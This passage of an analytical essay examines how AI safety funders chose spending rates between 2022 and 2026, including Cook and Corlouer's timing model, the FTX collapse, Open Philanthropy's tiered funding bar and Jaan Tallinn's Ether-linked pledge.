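The model only weakly supports spending more. Its recommended rate for using up the stock is no more than about 3% a year with a median of 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% with a median of 2030. The model doesn't settle how fast to spend money on things that last, such as training researchers, which is a large part of what AI safety funders pay for.

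In all the results, the most intense direct work also begins after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. A reader found this so counterintuitive that it might count against the model. The authors explained that the stock grows by 40% a year at first, so waiting can still be worthwhile while the chance of AGI is falling slowly. Almost any plan would involve waiting if people, skills and trust really grew that fast.

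On 29 November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation to the original model, partly because a reader had suggested one. He drew most inputs at random from his ranges and looked for spending rates that worked well across the draws. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards.

This is probably better advice for an uncertain funder than any of the nine cases, because nobody knew which case was true. It is also much more cautious. A constant 4% was the benchmark the other schedules were meant to beat, and it falls within the simulation's best range. The simulation still favours spending more than 3%, but it used few samples, and Cook called the results preliminary.

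### The cost of losing half the money

Cook and Corlouer also tested how much the funder's starting capital matters. The middle column of the table below is U, the discounted chance of success.

| Starting capital | U | Compared with $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 0.092 | 29% |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 69% |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 100% |
| $4.4 billion | 0.332 | 105% |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 122% |
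| $40 billion | 0.668 | 211% |

Losing half the capital lowers U by about 31%, from 0.317 to 0.219. The drop is less than half because capital has diminishing returns and the funder keeps the research and influence it already has. Each additional billion dollars adds about five percentage points to U between $2 billion and $4 billion, but only one point between $4 billion and $40 billion.

FTX went bankrupt a few weeks after publication. Bankman-Fried's $17 billion was 53% of the wealth in Cook and Corlouer's estimate, so losing it would cut the money for AI by about half if every donor gave the same share. The true loss in the model would be more than 31%, because the 20% growth rate also depended on his fortune.

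The model also recommends that a poorer funder spend a smaller share of its remaining money. A funder with $40 billion spends at a much higher rate than one with $400 million, because the richer one can reach the steep part of the curve quickly and the poorer one has to save first. In the standard formula, the spending rate doesn't depend on wealth.

Extra money seems very effective in the table. An additional $400 million raises U by 1.5 percentage points, which works out to about $27 billion per world saved. Cotra's conservative estimate for the last longtermist dollar was $200 trillion per world saved, over 7,000 times as much.

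Some of the difference comes from what the table covers. Cook and Corlouer told users to enter probabilities only for worlds in which funders can change the outcome, leaving out those where AGI will go well or badly regardless. If funders can change the outcome in only one world in ten, $27 billion becomes $270 billion. The best schedule stays the same, because the gains from every schedule shrink by the same proportion. The table is therefore more useful for comparing levels of funding than for estimating the absolute chance of success.

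### Why the advice is faster than Dickens's

Dickens's best plan for a median ten years away was to spend about 5% a year in the first decade, while Cook and Corlouer's schedules for a median eight years away set spending at 25% to 35%.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the models treat money left over after AGI. The donors in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* still value that money, so they have a reason to save even when AGI is close. In Cook and Corlouer's model, as in the draft that Dickens dropped, leftover money has no value.

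Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that some funders would value leftover money. Cook later defended leaving that value out of the model. He thought AGI would most likely cause humanity to go extinct or lose control of its future, and that even most good outcomes would look so strange that capital might not matter. A donor who shares this view has reason to prefer the faster schedule, while one who expects to do a lot of good with money after AGI should give more weight to Dickens's.

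Another reason Cook and Corlouer recommended faster spending is that their funder can buy influence far more cheaply now than later, whereas Dickens's donors spend only on research before AGI. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that capital would grow very fast, which raised the best spending rate in their model.

### Limits and objections

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, especially if AGI is far off. Universities and AI companies might do a lot of this work. It can be left out of the model if there is very little of it, and the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is enough to solve the problem. The model works badly for the cases in between, where a funder would most need advice.

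The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. The authors expected this to matter little if AGI was near, but thought it might matter more if AGI was distant. The model leaves out how AI progress and safety research affect each other. Better AI tools might speed up safety research, and a large increase in spending might draw more attention and investment to AI. The authors did not expect these effects to change the results much.

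Cook and Corlouer's model assumes that returns to spending diminish at the same rate in every year. They recognised that funders had too few staff to judge grants and too few projects that could absorb a lot of money, and that early grants might fix both problems. If the model accounted for this, its optimal spending rate might rise gradually. As it stands, a funder who quadruples its budget overnight gets the same returns as one who takes ten years, so the model is least reliable on how quickly to move from 3% to the higher rates. The Future Fund had already had problems with grantmaking capacity that year.

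One reader could not decide whether a gain of 5% to 35% was a simple way to do much more good or was small compared with other mistakes effective altruists might be making. The reader also suspected that lowering the funding bar enough to reach the recommended rate would be a terrible idea, and that something in the model must therefore be wrong. The discussion produced two possible explanations. Careless spending might give the movement a reputation for waste, so that some extra grants would do harm, or funders might already have paid for everything worth paying for.

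The model excludes both possibilities because every extra dollar in it does some good. The spring 2022 complaints about easy money support the concern about waste. The idea that nothing worth funding was left is less plausible, because the field was still growing quickly.

Philip Trammell raised the most serious technical objections. He thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. But a funder who controls only part of that budget has to consider how the others will respond, which turns the problem into a game. Trammell's own models were games of this kind, which he thought partly explained his different conclusions.

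Cook called this a fair point. He said the project had started with work to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, and that work had only one large funder. He still thought the assumption was good enough for AI risk as a whole, because the main donors shared a goal. The assumption was probably a reasonable approximation in October 2022, when two funders held most of the money. It is less useful to a small donor, whose best choice depends on what those two do.

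Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable. In one, Cook and Corlouer expected spending to achieve less during the fire alarm, so they lowered the exponent for research from 0.3 to 0.05, but the effect of this change depends on the unit of money. If spending of $100 million is measured in millions, it produces 100^0.3, or about 4.0, units of research a year normally and 100^0.05, or about 1.3, during the alarm. If the same sum is measured in billions, it produces about 0.5 units normally and 0.9 during the alarm, so the alarm makes spending more effective instead of less.

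Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending during an alarm and that the program used millions, so the effect was never reversed. He suggested keeping the same exponent and multiplying the result by a constant instead. The simulation avoids this error because it uses the same returns before and during the alarm. But the gains of 36% and 56% from a fire alarm depend on the error, and Cook later said he had not recalculated the results with a corrected method.

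He added that the main schedules would probably be too fast if funders expected many good uses for money after an alarm. This does not fit well with the earlier finding that an alarm raises spending beforehand. Both could be true if a brief alarm with poor returns encourages early spending and one with excellent returns encourages saving, but the published results don't test that.

Trammell recommended that anyone calculating the best schedule start from this model and check its details very carefully. That seems fair. The general advice to spend more than 3% deserves much more confidence than the specific rates, because it held in the nine cases, with slower growth rates and in the simulation, though all of these share the same basic equations.

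### Did any funder use it?

The model was published months after Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund had announced plans to spend more, too late to have caused the expansion of 2021 and 2022. Corlouer had started on the project at a fellowship in the summer of 2021, so funders could have heard about early results, but the acknowledgements mention no discussions with either funder.

Funders could have used the model in later decisions. Neither the post nor Cook's later comments name one that did, but authors often don't learn who has relied on their work. Cook later cited the model to support his view that donors should give more aggressively, though he called its treatment of the question crude. He also hoped to publish an update that included Trammell's corrections and assumed less total funding and shorter timelines.

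If a funder cited the model, that alone would be weak evidence that the model had influenced its spending, because the funder could choose inputs that match its existing rate. The model has about 40 inputs, and reasonable values for them produce spending rates from 5% to 35%. A funder that already gave away 12% a year could cite the case with medium difficulty and a 2040 median, and one that already gave away 30% could cite the 2030 median.

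The collapse of FTX makes it harder to tell whether the model influenced funders. A funder that slowed its spending after losing money might have been following the model's recommendation for poorer funders, or might have had less to give.

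## November 2022 to early 2023: the FTX collapse and a higher funding bar

Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two colleagues said that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded them. They thought the fund would probably not honour many of its commitments. The bankruptcy filing put all 134 companies in the FTX group under the protection of an American court.

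It was unclear how much grantees stood to lose. The fund had reported $132 million of grants and investments by June, while the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page puts its lifetime grants at around $100 million. Forbes credited the wider FTX Foundation with $160 million by September, according to *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022). Part of the difference between these totals may be money the fund had promised but not paid. A second article in Fortune (2022) listed some of the largest grants, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which both MacAskill and Beckstead advised.

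Grantees who had already been paid could not be sure of keeping the money, because a bankrupt company can sometimes recover past payments and share them among its creditors. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel described two kinds of these "clawbacks" in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The more common kind covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, and she thought FTX would probably ask for some or all of that money back. The other kind covers payments made in the two years before it, but is harder to prove because it rests on a claim that the company moved money to keep it from creditors. All of the Future Fund's grants fell within the two years, since it had opened only in February. Anyone with a binding promise of money not yet paid could file a claim as an unsecured creditor, but might receive nothing.

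The threat of having to return FTX money lasted two years, until the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reported. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, an update from Open Philanthropy's legal team, reported that the bankrupt companies recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. The companies' lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations and decided that the smallest were not worth pursuing, although many people with grants below $50,000 had received demand letters. While the threat lasted, a careful grantee had reason to hold some of its grant in reserve, so the collapse probably reduced spending by more than the value of the unpaid grants.

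Other funders offered help within a week. Nonlinear offered emergency funding on 13 November, according to the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* page. Three days later, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees of the FTX Future Fund, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It promised to consider the benefits of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, which it warned was about to rise. One reader suggested that it guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and spare many people a distraction, but Open Philanthropy did not expect to do so. Another reader pointed out that insurance can make a lawsuit more likely, because the other side knows somebody can pay.

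### Less money and more applicants

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but Berger reported that its assets lost almost half their value over 2022. Karnofsky blamed general market movements, particularly the fall in the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. He added that Meta made up less of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed, but he gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell how much of the loss came from Meta.

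Both events raised the funding bar. With half the assets, Open Philanthropy could give only half as much at the same spending rate. The end of the Future Fund left more projects competing for the same money, though it did not reduce Open Philanthropy's capital. The number of people and organisations working on longtermist causes was also growing, which would have pushed the bar up even without the crash.

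Within days of the collapse, Karnofsky paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Staff could still make grants that were urgent and very likely to clear a higher bar, especially small ones. Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments and said it would prevent harmful disruption to its core grantees. Karnofsky expected the pause to last about a month and still planned to spend billions of dollars on longtermist causes over the coming decades.

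Some readers wanted Open Philanthropy to spend much more for a year or so, to keep good projects running until other donors appeared. Others thought the Future Fund's weakest projects should get at most a few months' money to wind down. One reader suggested that a funder that can predict its bar will fall should lower it now, because otherwise it will reject grants this year that are better than ones it will accept later.

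By that rule, the right response depended on how long the shortage would last. FTX's founders had promised to give away a fortune over many years, so their ruin made money scarcer in 2030 as well as in 2023. Unless a similarly large donor was likely to appear soon, Open Philanthropy had good reason to raise its bar immediately and keep it high.

### From a ranked list to a budget

Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had no precise bar for longtermist grants, only general guidance for staff on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. Open Philanthropy ended the pause with new guidance around the turn of the year, and published Karnofsky's account of it on 30 January 2023.

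Staff began by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders. They relied on rough estimates and intuition.

The basic instruction was to rank one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Karnofsky later decided that impact per dollar would have been a better criterion, and suspected that most staff had used it anyway. The two criteria can produce different rankings. Suppose a $10 million grant does 90 units of good per million dollars and a $100,000 grant does 100 units per million. A funder that can make only one should choose the larger grant, which does 900 units of good in total compared with 10 for the smaller, but a funder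 working down a list until its budget runs out should rank the smaller grant first because it does more good per dollar.

Karnofsky calculated the budget separately, by asking how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. At a 5% return after inflation, it could spend about 8% of the initial capital a year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50. Longtermist work had received about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding up to the end of 2022. To decide how much capital counted as longtermist, he assumed that this share would end up between 30% and 50%. He called that range conservative because a review then under way might give longtermist work more than half.

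He did not publish the budget in dollars. If Open Philanthropy had $10 billion for all causes, his assumptions would allow these yearly longtermist budgets:

| Time to use up the capital | 30% for longtermist work | 50% for longtermist work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $165 million | $275 million |
| 20 years | $240 million | $400 million |

Raising the longtermist share from 30% to 50% increases the budget by two thirds, while cutting the horizon from 50 years to 20 increases it by less than half. How money was split between causes therefore affected the budget more than the choice of horizon within this range.

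Staff then divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They worked out what it would have cost to fund everything in tier 2 and above, then tier 3 and above, and so on. With what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", they agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions. For example, a grant should not take too long to investigate, and Open Philanthropy should not imply a very long commitment, because it might stop funding tier 5 if better opportunities kept appearing.

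### How much higher the bar was

Measured in dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking in those 18 months would have passed the higher bar outright, or about 70% if tier 5 counted too. Karnofsky gave the midpoint, 55%, as a reasonable single estimate. The rule left staff a lot of discretion, since total spending would be 75% higher if they funded all of tier 5 than if they funded none of it.

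Haydn Belfield, a reader who tried to reconstruct the list from public records, found 142 grants worth about $235 million. The ten largest made up more than half of the total. One of them, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre on technology policy, accounted for 17%. If that grant had fallen on the other side of the funding bar, the share that passed would have changed by 17 percentage points. The 55% is therefore a poor guide to the chances of an ordinary applicant seeking, say, $50,000.

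Belfield took this to mean, roughly, that a new project now had to be better than the average longtermist grant of the previous 18 months. That is close, although if 55% of the dollars passed, the bar was slightly below the median dollar. Todd asked how much the bar had risen in expected impact, for example whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good. Karnofsky had no good answer, and said he had ranked the grants in large part because the value of longtermist grants was hard to quantify.

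He still expected longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because there were so many more good projects that nobody else would fund. The public figures make this plausible. Belfield's total is about $157 million a year. If only 55% of such grants now passed, Open Philanthropy would need about $130 million a year of more opportunities of similar quality to keep its spending from falling. The Future Fund had reported about that much in grants and investments for its first four months. Many of those projects would also have failed the new test, but the field was still growing.

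When a reader asked whether many existing projects would lose their funding, Karnofsky said he expected more discontinuations than usual, but that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan. Berger expected Open Philanthropy to recommend over $700 million in grants across all causes in 2023, slightly more than in 2022. It had previously aimed to triple its 2021 giving by 2024 or 2025, but no longer had a definite goal for those years.

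### About 4% a year

Karnofsky said that spending could roughly double before it would be on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. That pace is 8% a year, so the new policy implied spending about 4%. This is lower than even the 5.5% that would use up the capital in 50 years, and at a steady 5% return the money would never run out.

The estimated rate depends on the return and on what "roughly double" means. If he meant that spending could rise by 75% to 125%, the rate was between 3.6% and 4.6%. The rate would be 3.4% with a 3% return and 4.7% with a 7% return. Belfield's count is a loose check on the estimate. If $157 million was 4% of the longtermist capital, that capital was about $3.9 billion, and Open Philanthropy had between $8 billion and $13 billion for all causes. Half of Todd's 2021 estimate of $22.5 billion falls within that range.

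Starting at 4% was compatible with the donors' wish to give their money away, as long as spending grew. With a 5% return, spending would then have to rise by about 2% a year to use up the capital in 50 years, or 8% a year to use it up in 20. Karnofsky expected opportunities to grow faster than capital for a few years, then at about the same rate. He also hoped that other funders would have arrived by the time the money ran out. So he had a view of how spending should change over time, though he had not derived it from a model.

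The 4% was below the 5% minimum that Cook and Corlouer had recommended three months earlier, and a third of their figure for medium difficulty and a 2040 median. But their percentages apply to all donors' money for AI risk, while Karnofsky's applies to one funder's money for AI, biosecurity and community growth, so Open Philanthropy could have been spending its AI money faster than the rest. Cook and Corlouer also advised slower spending if capital was smaller or grew more slowly than in their main case, and it clearly grew more slowly after the crash.

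The best spending rate in Cook's later simulation was 4% to 6%, and Dickens's model, summarised in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, gave about 3% once AGI was assumed to be a few decades away. So the new policy was slow compared with Cook and Corlouer's main results, but someone who took all of this work seriously could have defended it.

The comparison with global health is more awkward, because Open Philanthropy had estimated that the best spending rate for charities like those GiveWell recommends was 8% to 10% a year, about twice the longtermist rate. In that model, faster spending was better partly because good opportunities would become scarcer, and AGI could make AI safety grants useless far more abruptly. The lower longtermist rate makes sense if better grants were about to appear, or if the field could not yet use more money well, but Karnofsky did not compare the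 two rates.

### What Karnofsky said about formal methods

Karnofsky wrote that the best way to set the bar, in theory, was the last-dollar method that Cotra had worked on, which uses estimates of the value per dollar of each grant and of unknown future grants. He had tried it and seen a number of other attempts, but none had produced recommendations that he believed or understood enough to override his informal judgement. He did not think the approach was hopeless, but he thought that doing it well enough to affect decisions would take far more time than anyone had yet spent, and he preferred to use that time to find and assess grants.

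Karnofsky was describing estimates of what grants achieve, and he named no particular attempt, so his remark isn't a verdict on Cook and Corlouer's model. A timing model can compute a yearly budget without estimating what individual grants achieve. Open Philanthropy could have kept its ranked list and used a timing model in place of the 20-to-50-year horizon. We can't tell from the remark whether he had considered doing that.

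The two kinds of work overlap. To compare a grant today with an unknown grant in 2035, a funder needs some view of how much good money will do in 2035, which timing models are meant to calculate. Cook and Corlouer's shadow price of money is one way to express the value of a last dollar. Karnofsky distrusted the attempts he had seen because he couldn't believe or understand their recommendations well enough to act on them, and the same objection would apply to a model with about 40 uncertain inputs. Judging by his standards, he probably would not have let such a model set the budget, though he did not say so.

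The ranking could not settle when to spend either. A funder with $150 million to spend can use it to choose which grants to drop, but not to decide whether $150 million is the right amount. To decide that, the funder has to judge whether the next grant on the list is worth more than spending the same money later. Karnofsky acknowledged that a ranking could depend on how good the ranker expected future opportunities to be, though he doubted that disagreements about this had much effect.

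### Why not spend it all in ten years?

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another reader, thought a horizon of 20 to 50 years was very conservative given that many people's AI timelines had shortened. He asked why Open Philanthropy did not consider spending all of at least its AI money in five to ten years. He said that Cotra had publicly shortened her timelines, but that he knew of no resulting change in Open Philanthropy's spending plans. Robi Rahman added that it made no sense to fund 50 years of AI alignment research if AGI was 20 years away. He argued that a funder who believed in short timelines should spend the money now or invest it in something that would still be useful after AGI.

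Karnofsky, by then on leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety, replied in March 2023. He argued that a median date for transformative AI well under 20 years away would not obviously justify a faster spend-down, because Open Philanthropy might want extra money for a "crunch time" close to transformative AI, when it would be much clearer what to do. Even a 10% to 25% chance of longer timelines was, he thought, some reason to hold money back. Faster spending could be right if the available grants were good enough even with a lower bar, but having "eyeballed the stack rank", he did not think they were.

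Longer timelines are a weak argument for waiting unless later grants are also better. A dollar invested for 20 years at 5% becomes $2.65. If the money has a 25% chance of still being useful by then, its expected value is 66 cents, and if the chance is 10%, its expected value is 27 cents. Later grants would have to do 1.5 to 3.8 times as much good per dollar for waiting to break even. That may be true of the first dollars saved, since a field with no money left in 20 years would have excellent opportunities going unfunded, but it is less plausible for most of a fortune.

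Most of the case for saving therefore depends on crunch time. Cook agreed with Karnofsky and said the reply fitted the spending models Cook had worked on, which allowed for a period when funders can spend a large share of what remains. In Cook and Corlouer's published results, however, a warning of this kind raised the best rate of spending beforehand. A reserve also helps only if the funder recognises the period when it comes and can find enough people and projects to absorb the money quickly. The Future Fund had struggled to find them a few months earlier.

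Karnofsky's judgement about the quality of available grants was the most direct evidence he offered, since he had just read through a ranking of grants. This evidence was limited because the ranking contained grants that people had already proposed and funders had already made. A commitment to spend much faster might have prompted larger proposals or encouraged people to start new organisations.

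### The secret tiers

Karnofsky gave little public detail about the bar, because he had defined it by comparison with particular grants. A reader who worked with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the whole list of grants. GiveWell named the programmes it thought were above and below its bar and invited criticism. If longtermist funders did the same, founders would know which kinds of projects could get funding, and other donors could fund good work that Open Philanthropy had passed over. The reader said that uncertainty about future funding already made people more hesitant to start organisations in biosecurity than in global health.

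Another reader objected that people would treat the tiers as grades for whole organisations, when staff had assessed only specific grants, often using private information. Organisations would also ask for explanations, which would take up staff time. Belfield estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to contact 100 to 120 grantees just to ask their permission, and that some would dispute their tiers. Because staff had made the list quickly to find a cut-off, one reader suggested assuming that each tier could be off by one in either direction.

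Several grantees volunteered to have their tiers made public, including the heads of Rethink Priorities (a research organisation) and Lightcone (which runs online forums and other projects on existential risk). Jonas Vollmer volunteered the Atlas Fellowship, then changed his mind because he didn't trust readers to interpret the tiers correctly. Others asked Open Philanthropy to at least tell grantees their tiers privately. The head of Rethink Priorities understood that Open Philanthropy had not done so. Karnofsky's replies in March dealt with other questions.

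There is a reasonable case for keeping individual tiers private, but Open Philanthropy could have published its total longtermist capital and target budget without embarrassing any grantee. Outsiders could then have calculated the spending rate directly, and smaller funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, could have better judged how much of the field's needs they might have to meet.

### Testing the decision for influence

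Open Philanthropy could have used a timing model. Trammell, Dickens, and Cook and Corlouer had all published theirs before the collapse, and Open Philanthropy had its own simulation for global health.

Karnofsky was unusually specific about what he relied on: the ranking, the horizon, the assumed longtermist share and a good deal of intuition. He called the process "very messy" and pragmatic, and he mentioned no timing model, even when readers pressed him about AI timelines. The spend-down formula provided an anchor, but it is not a timing model, because it shows only how long the money will last at a given rate, not which rate does the most good. The 50-year end of the range probably came from the donors' wish to spend down, as it had in the health model. Karnofsky did not explain where the 20 years came from.

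Karnofsky expected longtermist grants to stay level or grow even though assets had almost halved, so the spending rate had to rise sharply compared with the end of 2021. Cook and Corlouer had recommended a rise, but the reasons Karnofsky gave were the growth of the field and the grantees whom the Future Fund's collapse had left without funding. These reasons can explain the decision without that recommendation.

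The standard formula can also give the implied 4%, using a 5% return, η = 1.5 and a 3.5% discount rate. That discount rate corresponds to an almost exactly even chance of AGI within 20 years, which many people concerned about AI would have found a sensible estimate in early 2023. If Karnofsky had published only the 4% rate and his AI timelines, an outsider might well have concluded that he had used the formula.

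## 2020–2026: Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute

Open Philanthropy set its longtermist budget by asking how long its capital should last. Three smaller funders decided how fast to spend in other ways. Jaan Tallinn promised to give a minimum amount each year, tied to the price of the cryptocurrency Ether. The Long-Term Future Fund spent roughly what its donors gave it, and the Future of Life Institute drew on a windfall.

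### Tallinn's pledge

Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a commitment covering 2020 to 2024. The minimum followed a simple rule:

minimum grants in a year = 20,000 × the lowest dollar price of one Ether that year

In 2023, for example, the lowest price was $1,190.03, so Tallinn owed 20,000 × $1,190.03, or $23.8 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reports $44 million of grants, or $43.2 million excluding administration and software.

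The pledge covered "endpoint grants", which reach the organisations that do the work. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn included $1.9 million that he gave to other grantmakers in that year's total, but he thought some of it probably should not count. One recipient was "PPF", presumably the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which saves nearly everything it receives.

Because the promised minimum was based on the year's lowest price, Tallinn could sell 20,000 coins on any day of the year and raise at least that amount before tax and fees. A short boom also would not raise the minimum. If Ether rose from $1,000 to $3,000 in one year and fell back to $1,000 in the next, he would owe $20 million in both years. He would owe $60 million only if the price stayed at $3,000 or above for a whole calendar year.

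The last column below converts his giving into Ether at the year's lowest price.

| Year | Lowest price | Minimum ($ million) | Given ($ million) | Given, in Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2.2 | 4.3 | about 40,000 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | 14.4 | 22 | 30,600 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | 19.9 | 23 | 23,100 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | 23.8 | 44 | 37,000 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | 42.0 | 51 | 24,300 |

Over the five years, Tallinn gave about $144 million, roughly 40% more than he had promised. He exceeded the minimum every year. The margin was largest in 2020, when *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* reported about twice the required amount, and smallest in 2022, when *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reported grants only 16% above the minimum. Ether crashed in 2022, but its lowest price was still higher than in early 2021, so the minimum rose by 38%. The pledge therefore required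 him to give more in the year that falling share prices led Open Philanthropy to cut its plans.

Tallinn's giving grew twelvefold in dollars between 2020 and 2024 but did not grow in Ether. A donor who held a fixed number of coins and wanted to spend faster as AGI came closer would have given away more coins each year, and the table shows no such trend. This is only a rough test, because Tallinn has not published the size of his fortune in these overviews. He may have held fewer coins by 2024, in which case the same number would be a larger share.

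The pledge ended in 2024. In April 2025 Tallinn said that his giving would continue. He reported over $4 million of grants in the first quarter and promised at least $10 million for that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He did not announce another multi-year rule. The new promise was less than a quarter of his 2024 minimum, but he soon gave far more than he had promised.

### How other people divide his money

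SFF organises grant rounds in which a changing group of "recommenders" evaluates applications on Tallinn's behalf. Other donors have taken part, though he has been the largest. The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process".

Each recommender draws a curve for every application, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to a research group is worth 10 units, falling steadily to zero at $1 million, and the first dollar to a training programme is worth 6 units, falling steadily to zero at $600,000. With $600,000 to divide, the recommender should give $500,000 to the research group and $100,000 to the programme. The next dollar to either is then worth 5 units, so moving money between them would gain nothing.

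Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software combines all the curves and proposes a grant for each applicant. In 2025 it also simulated an extra recommender by averaging everyone's curves, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

Under this process, an applicant can receive a large grant because a few recommenders think very highly of it, even if the rest do not. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a $1.6 million recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. Three recommenders with a special interest in freedom accounted for almost all of it, while the six on the main track together accounted for $46,000.

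A full round takes six to eight months. Applicants who need money sooner can get a "speculation grant" from someone Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. The money usually arrives within a month of approval. About $6 million of the money recommended in 2025 had already been paid out as speculation grants.

### Can the recommenders save?

The method could easily handle saving. In the example above, a recommender with $1 million would give $700,000 to the research group and $300,000 to the programme, and the next dollar to either would be worth 3 units. If a dollar saved for next year were worth 4 units, the recommender should instead give $600,000 to the research group and $200,000 to the programme, and save the remaining $200,000. The value of a saved dollar would then be the funding bar.

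But the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes curves only for applications and recommenders, not for money kept until a later year. Recommenders can rate an application poorly, but the fund describes no way for them to say they would rather fund something in 2028. That choice seems to be left to Tallinn, who can save money by giving less to the round.

He seems to make that choice partly after seeing the evaluations, since fixed budgets would not have produced the 2025 results. SFF expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million that year and recommended $34.3 million. The freedom and fairness tracks were each expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the freedom track recommended $14 million and the fairness track $1.8 million.

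The yearly totals below are sums of the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*; the 2025 and 2026 figures come from its later pages.

| Year | Estimated in advance ($ million) | Announced total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (one round) | 1–2 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 3.3–4.5 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 17–22 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 13–18 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 19–31 | 42.3 |
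| 2024 | 6–19 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.3 |
| 2026 | 20–40 | – |

No round fell below its estimate, and all six from late 2022 to 2025 exceeded the top of the range. One of these did so only because it included $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised. Either SFF makes cautious estimates, or Tallinn often finds more worth funding than he expected, or both.

SFF's totals are a poor measure of Tallinn's giving. They fell by over 40% from 2023 to 2024 while his giving rose by 16%, so a lot of his money must have gone through other channels or through SFF rounds announced in another year.

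For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main round of $14 million to $28 million, with results expected in September. It also planned three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, estimated at $2 million to $4 million each, with results by the end of November. The fund wanted to support kinds of work it had rarely funded. It saw links between AI and all three subjects, but would also consider climate and animal projects unrelated to AI. A model that treats AGI as the main deadline would give little reason to add a climate round in 2026.

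### What limited Tallinn's giving

In April 2022, Tallinn expected that if the price of Ether held, he would have more money than SFF's process alone could handle, but the price fell. He had also written that he might count a large charitable project he had not yet reported.

Three years later the problem had reversed, and SFF's money was, in Tallinn's words, "getting ridiculously contested". Good Ventures had withdrawn from some areas by then, which probably sent more applicants to SFF. SFF began making some of its recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give too. At a rate of two to one, an organisation has to raise $500,000 elsewhere to collect a $1 million pledge. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total took this form, including 87% of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million. These pledges may bring in new donors, but they also make the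 pace of Tallinn's spending depend on how much other donors give.

If so many good applicants were competing, Tallinn could have given them more. But when the reader asked in 2025 about a plan for the end of his giving, he added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". Both remarks can be true if most applicants need a few hundred thousand dollars and few projects could use tens of millions well. Returns would then diminish steeply within each year, which would be a reason to spread the money over more years. But a donor who expects money to become worthless in two years should still spend everything before then, however weak the last grants are, unless those grants would do harm. Tallinn takes that danger seriously, and wrote in 2022 that possible side effects threaten the expected value of nearly all longtermist projects.

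### Did a model shape the pledge?

Trammell had published his first paper on patient philanthropy by 2020. The AI timing models by Dickens and by Cook and Corlouer came later, so they could not have shaped the original rule, though they could have affected how far Tallinn went beyond it.

Tallinn said that a market price set his minimum, and his yearly overviews mention no timing model. He is comfortable with formal methods, since he divides his grants using a table of utility functions and pays for the software that does it. In 2024 he spent $2 million on administration and software development for his philanthropy. He had the tools to estimate the value of saving, but he seems not to have asked the recommenders for an estimate.

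Ether's price explains most of the growth in Tallinn's giving between 2020 and 2024, but not the jump in 2023, when the minimum rose by 20% and his grants by 91%. That was the first full year after Cook and Corlouer recommended faster spending, but also the first after FTX's collapse left many projects without money. Tallinn also had a more direct reason for urgency. In a reply under the 2023 overview, he said the top priority should be to slow down the "extinction race" quickly, which would leave time for slower projects. He reached this view about when to spend without a formal model. In 2024 his giving, measured in Ether, fell almost to its 2022 level, which is evidence against a permanent increase in his spending rate.

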